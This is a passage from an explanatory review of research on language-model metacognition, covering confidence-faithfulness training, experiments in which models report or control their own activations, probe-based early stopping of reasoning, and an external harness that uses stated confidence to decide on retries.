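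During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the training program reinforces those that score above the group's average. The score rewards faithful confidence, along with correct answers, calibration against accuracy and the right format. The new element is a second judgement, in which the model predicts how faithful its stated confidences are. Let F be the actual share of sentences whose confidence is close enough to the measured consistency, and let F̂ be the model's prediction of that share. The program computes

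Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

and, for answers with above-average faithfulness, multiplies the faithfulness part of the reinforcement by 1 + Z. Suppose half of an answer's confidences are faithful and the model predicts 90 percent. Then Z is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, and an advantage of 0.20 over the group becomes 0.37. With a correct prediction of 50 percent, it would become 0.40. The extra reward for accurate self-assessment is therefore modest, and it never makes an unfaithful answer look good.

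The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from one trivia dataset and tested on ten datasets, including mathematics. The table shows faithfulness scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Before training | Training without self-assessment | Training with self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

GPT-5, with a prompt designed to encourage faithful confidence, scored 0.61. On Qwen3-8B, training without self-assessment raised the score on the training dataset from 0.53 to 0.75 but lowered the average over all ten datasets, apparently because the model had learned something specific to the trivia questions it was trained on. Adding self-assessment removed this weakness, and accuracy across the ten datasets rose from 55 percent in the untrained model to 57 percent. Liu and colleagues also had a separate language model turn the numerical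 confidences into phrases such as "I think", which kept the scores at 0.82 and 0.83. Because a separate model wrote these phrases, they do not show that the trained network itself produces suitable wording.

Liu and colleagues call the consistency of a model's answers its intrinsic confidence, but they measured it by sampling and did not record internal activity. Training may have connected the stated numbers to an uncertainty signal that was already there, or it may have created a new estimate. It could also have improved the score by making the model's answers more consistent until they matched its stated confidence. On the trivia dataset, stated confidence matched consistency at low levels as well as high ones, so training did not simply make both high on every question.

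To find out which of these happened, researchers could fit an uncertainty probe to the model before training and apply it to the model after training, using the same questions. If the probe's readings stay the same but the stated confidences start to follow them, training has changed how the model responds to the signal without changing the signal itself. Removing the probe's direction from the trained model's activations should then make its stated confidences less faithful to the signal, unless the model keeps a second copy of it.

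## Whether self-reports and external controllers can use the signals

Training can attach a new response to an existing signal, but other processes may be able to use the signal without further training. This suggests testing whether a signal is distinct from its usual control process by checking whether another process can also use it. For example, a model that normally abstains when uncertain might also be able to describe its uncertainty, and an added program might read the same activity and look up the answer.

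Passing the test shows that information is available outside its usual route, but not that it is a monitoring signal, because other processes can also read decisions. Kumaran's probe, for example, predicted whether Gemma would answer or abstain, which is closer to control than to monitoring.

### Teaching a model to report its own activity

In neurofeedback experiments, people see a score computed from their brain activity and try to change it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this method to test whether language models can report their own activity. Their reporting task works as follows:

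- Choose a direction in the residual stream at one layer.
- Take sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, average the model's activity over each sentence, and project the average onto the direction.
- Label a sentence 1 if its projection is above the median and 0 if it is below.
- Show the model a series of labelled sentences, then a new sentence, and check whether it gives "1" or "0" the higher logit.

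If the median is 1.5, for example, a sentence with a projection of 2.0 gets the label 1. The prompt describes the label as reflecting the activation of the model's "brain" but doesn't identify the direction that produced it. The model has to infer the direction from the examples.

One direction came from a logistic probe that separated moral from immoral behaviour. The others were principal components, which are directions at right angles to each other, ranked by how much the activity varies along them. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the labels more accurately when given more examples. It learned the moral direction fastest and most accurately, and it did better on early principal components than on later ones.

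Even so, the model did much worse than a linear classifier with direct access to its activity. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that the model can report only a small part of what its activity contains. In a related task, where the model had to change its activity along a given direction, they estimated that it could control between 32 and 128 of its 4,096 dimensions.

### Reading the activity or reading the sentence

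A model could also learn the labels from the meaning of the sentences, for example by recognising kindness if most sentences labelled 1 describe kind acts. The evidence against this explanation is indirect. Most of the principal components overlap little with the moral direction, yet the model could still partly report them, so moral content can't explain all of the results. But a component might instead reflect a sentence's length, topic or tone. Ji-An and colleagues do not claim that the task reveals any ability beyond ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

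*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard, called privileged access. A model has privileged access to a quantity if its internal state encodes the quantity in a form the model can use, and if an outsider who sees only the model's input and output cannot reliably recover it. One could apply this standard to the reporting task by giving the same labelled sentences to a second, equally capable model. If the second model predicted the labels just as well, the first model's success would not be evidence that it had monitored its own activity.

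Aoki and colleagues applied the standard to control instead of reporting. They told four models to repeat a fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score from 0 to 100, without explaining what the score measured. In two conditions, a probe on the model's activity produced the score, which rewarded a label such as positive sentiment in one condition and its opposite in the other. In a third condition, the scores were random.

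On sentences from film reviews, the probe's output rose in all three conditions. Across all models, layers and datasets, the two rewarded conditions differed significantly in the expected direction in 45 of 120 tests, and every effect was small. These results make it harder to attribute the earlier success at control to privileged access, although a model that fails this task may still have the ability.

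Even the significant results may not reflect control. The 40 tests on sentiment produced 24 of the 45, and in those tests the scores themselves could affect what the probe measures. If the activity drifts towards positive sentiment for an unrelated reason, the model sees rising scores when the program rewards positive sentiment and falling scores when it rewards negative sentiment. High scores resemble praise, so they could make the activity even more positive.

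### Reporting the strength of competing answers

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked models to report how strongly they represented two competing answers. This is closer to a monitoring signal than morality or sentiment, neither of which is one. In one example, the prompt states that George Auriol worked in London, when the correct answer is Paris, and then asks where he worked.

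To measure each answer's strength, the researchers recorded activity vectors while the model reasoned. For each vector, they ran the model separately on the text "Sure, I'll tell you about x", replacing the activity at "x" with the vector. If the model mentioned London, they counted the vector as containing London. An answer's dominance is the share of vectors that contain it. For example, if 90 of 200 vectors produce "Paris" and 40 produce "London", their dominance scores are 0.45 and 0.20.

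The researchers then showed the model 30 questions, each labelled with a low, medium or high dominance score for one of the answers, and asked it to predict the label for new questions. They did this with factual questions and with questions about what a pronoun refers to. Random guessing would be correct 33 percent of the time.

| Model | Accuracy, factual questions | Accuracy, pronoun questions |
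|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 42–48% | 39–43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46–54% | 34–35% |

The wording of the prompts could account for much of this. In the same study, Gemma's typical dominance scores favoured the correct answer by 0.34 when the prompt only mentioned the wrong one, and favoured the wrong answer by 0.35 when the prompt asserted it. A model could therefore predict many labels from whether the prompt asserts an answer. The 33 percent baseline may also be too low. If the three labels were not equally common among the new questions, always choosing the most common one would beat it.

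A second experiment changed Gemma's activity without changing the text, by inserting a vector that contained the wrong answer as the model read a factual question. The rate at which Gemma predicted high dominance then rose from 17 to 47 percent for the wrong answer and fell from 35 to 23 percent for the correct answer. Because the two rates moved in opposite directions, it is unlikely that the vector simply promoted the label for "high". On pronoun questions, Gemma's reports on the correct answer showed no clear pattern, and Llama's reports did not change.

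This is the best evidence here that a model's reports about competing answers depend on its internal state. However, inserting a vector for "London" may have much the same effect as adding the word to the prompt. Gemma might then classify the question as one that suggests London, without monitoring how strongly Gemma itself supports each answer. Comparing the effects of inserting "London" in a neutral context and as an asserted answer, with vectors of equal size, would help distinguish these explanations.

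### Representations that a model can put into words

A more general approach is to look for all the representations a model could express in words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, connect such representations to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience. According to this theory, a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other uses, while most processing remains automatic and inaccessible. If language models have something similar, a signal inside the workspace would pass the separability test, because several processes could use it.

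The Jacobian lens is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a secondary account, the lens measures an activation's average causal effect on the model's eventual output across many contexts. It can therefore pick up effects that pass through later layers, which the logit lens skips.

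In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache write that the reportable representations lie in a band of intermediate layers. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that verbal confidence was easiest to read from Gemma's activity before the final layers.

However, a model can be likely to output a word without reporting an internal state. A representation that makes "Paris" likely may just be part of how the model produces the answer. For a monitoring signal, the relevant words would be "unsure", "wrong" and the like, and their likelihood would have to depend on the state of the model's own processing, because a story about an unsure character in the input might also make "unsure" likely.

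### Stopping when a probe expects the answer to be right

A program outside the network can also use a signal, as when a probe for planted errors triggered a retry. Such a program is separable from the network by design, so developers can change its threshold without changing the network. If the program succeeds, it can reveal useful information that the network did not fully act on. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find that models often have information about how hard a task is but do not adapt their behaviour to it.

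Reasoning models often reach the right answer and then keep checking it. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to judge when such a model could stop. They split its reasoning at phrases such as "wait" and "double-check", then had another language model find the answer in each part and mark it right or wrong. The probe learned to predict these marks from the reasoning model's final-layer activity at the end of each part.

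One test of early stopping used R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A program accepted the first answer whose predicted chance of being right exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, for example, successive scores of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 would end the reasoning at the third answer.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy on MATH | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 88.6% | 0% |
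| Threshold 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |
| Threshold 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |

The 24 percent saving came with a drop in accuracy of 0.4 percentage points, or about two of the 500 test questions, although the paper's abstract describes it as having no loss in performance. The saving at equal accuracy was 19 percent. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave an accuracy of about 82.5 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for a probe threshold of 0.80 that used a similar number of tokens.

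The program reduces computation, so more computation cannot explain this result. But the gain may not depend on the model's activity. An answer reached three times is more likely to be right than one reached once, and a program could detect the repetition from the text alone. Comparing the probe with a rule that stops when two successive answers agree would show how much the activity adds.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model encodes whether its answer is correct but does not use this information efficiently. The wasted tokens could mean that the model does not use the signal, or that it stops only when the signal is very strong. The model was trained on another model's texts, so it may also have learned from them to check answers repeatedly. If the model uses the signal at all, it should stop sooner after answers with higher probe scores, even when the questions are equally difficult.

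The probe's usefulness also depends on the subject. A probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.84 on that dataset but 0.63 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on logic puzzles reached only 0.67 on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could guide models to use the signal better, either during training or as the models answer. But if developers rely on a readout in training or oversight, it may stop tracking what it originally measured.

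### A controller that uses stated confidence

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, built a controller that needs no access to a model's activity. They asked nine models to state their confidence before and after solving problems. These scores were related to accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low. The researchers therefore built a program, which they call a metacognitive harness, to make that decision for Claude Sonnet 4.6:

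- Ask the model, before it does any work, how likely it is to solve the problem.
- Have it solve the problem and then rate its confidence in the answer.
- Pass both scores to a small classifier, trained on 100 separate problems, which decides whether to accept the answer or try again.
- Before each new attempt, show the model its earlier answers, confidence scores and reasons for doubt, but not its earlier reasoning.
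- If there are several attempts, have the model compare their reasoning, without the confidence scores, and choose one answer.

The researchers tested the harness on 1,859 expert-level science, programming and visual reasoning problems, and compared it with other ways of spending more computation.

| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
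| Criticise and revise the answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Extend the reasoning | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, chosen by a reward model | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, chosen by a language model | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

The harness scored 8.6 percentage points higher than a single attempt and 3.2 higher than the best alternative, which cost almost twice as much. Greater spending can't explain the harness's lead over the two methods that always make four attempts. However, these comparisons do not isolate the value of the confidence scores, because the harness also differs in what it shows the model before a retry and how it chooses the final answer.

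A smaller test on 100 problems comes closer to isolating the effect of the confidence scores. It compared the full harness with a version that made the same average number of attempts but chose at random when to retry. A single attempt got 44.0 percent right, random retries 45.7 percent and the full harness 47.0 percent. More computation and the rest of the harness's design therefore account for over half of the 3-point gain. That leaves 1.3 points, or about one problem, for the confidence-based decisions, and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

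The scores did help the harness decide when to stop. First attempts that it accepted were right 76.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.6 percent for the random version. Accuracy rose most, from 16 to 42 percent, on problems where the model had been least confident after its first attempt, and fell from 67 to 64 percent where its confidence was high. Any retries would produce part of this pattern, because problems that the model usually gets wrong leave more room for improvement.

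The confidence scores also seem to reflect the difficulty of a problem more than the quality of a particular answer. Their standard deviation was 0.270 across problems but typically 0.048 across attempts at the same problem. Choosing the attempt with the highest confidence gave 44.0 percent accuracy in the smaller test, no better than a single attempt. The harness therefore hides the scores when the model chooses its final answer.

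Cao and colleagues conclude that strong models may already have useful self-knowledge but need a harness to act on it. Their results show that an external program can use a model's stated confidence, but not that the model's activity contained the same information before the program prompted for it. Kumaran and colleagues' probes did find some such information in Gemma.
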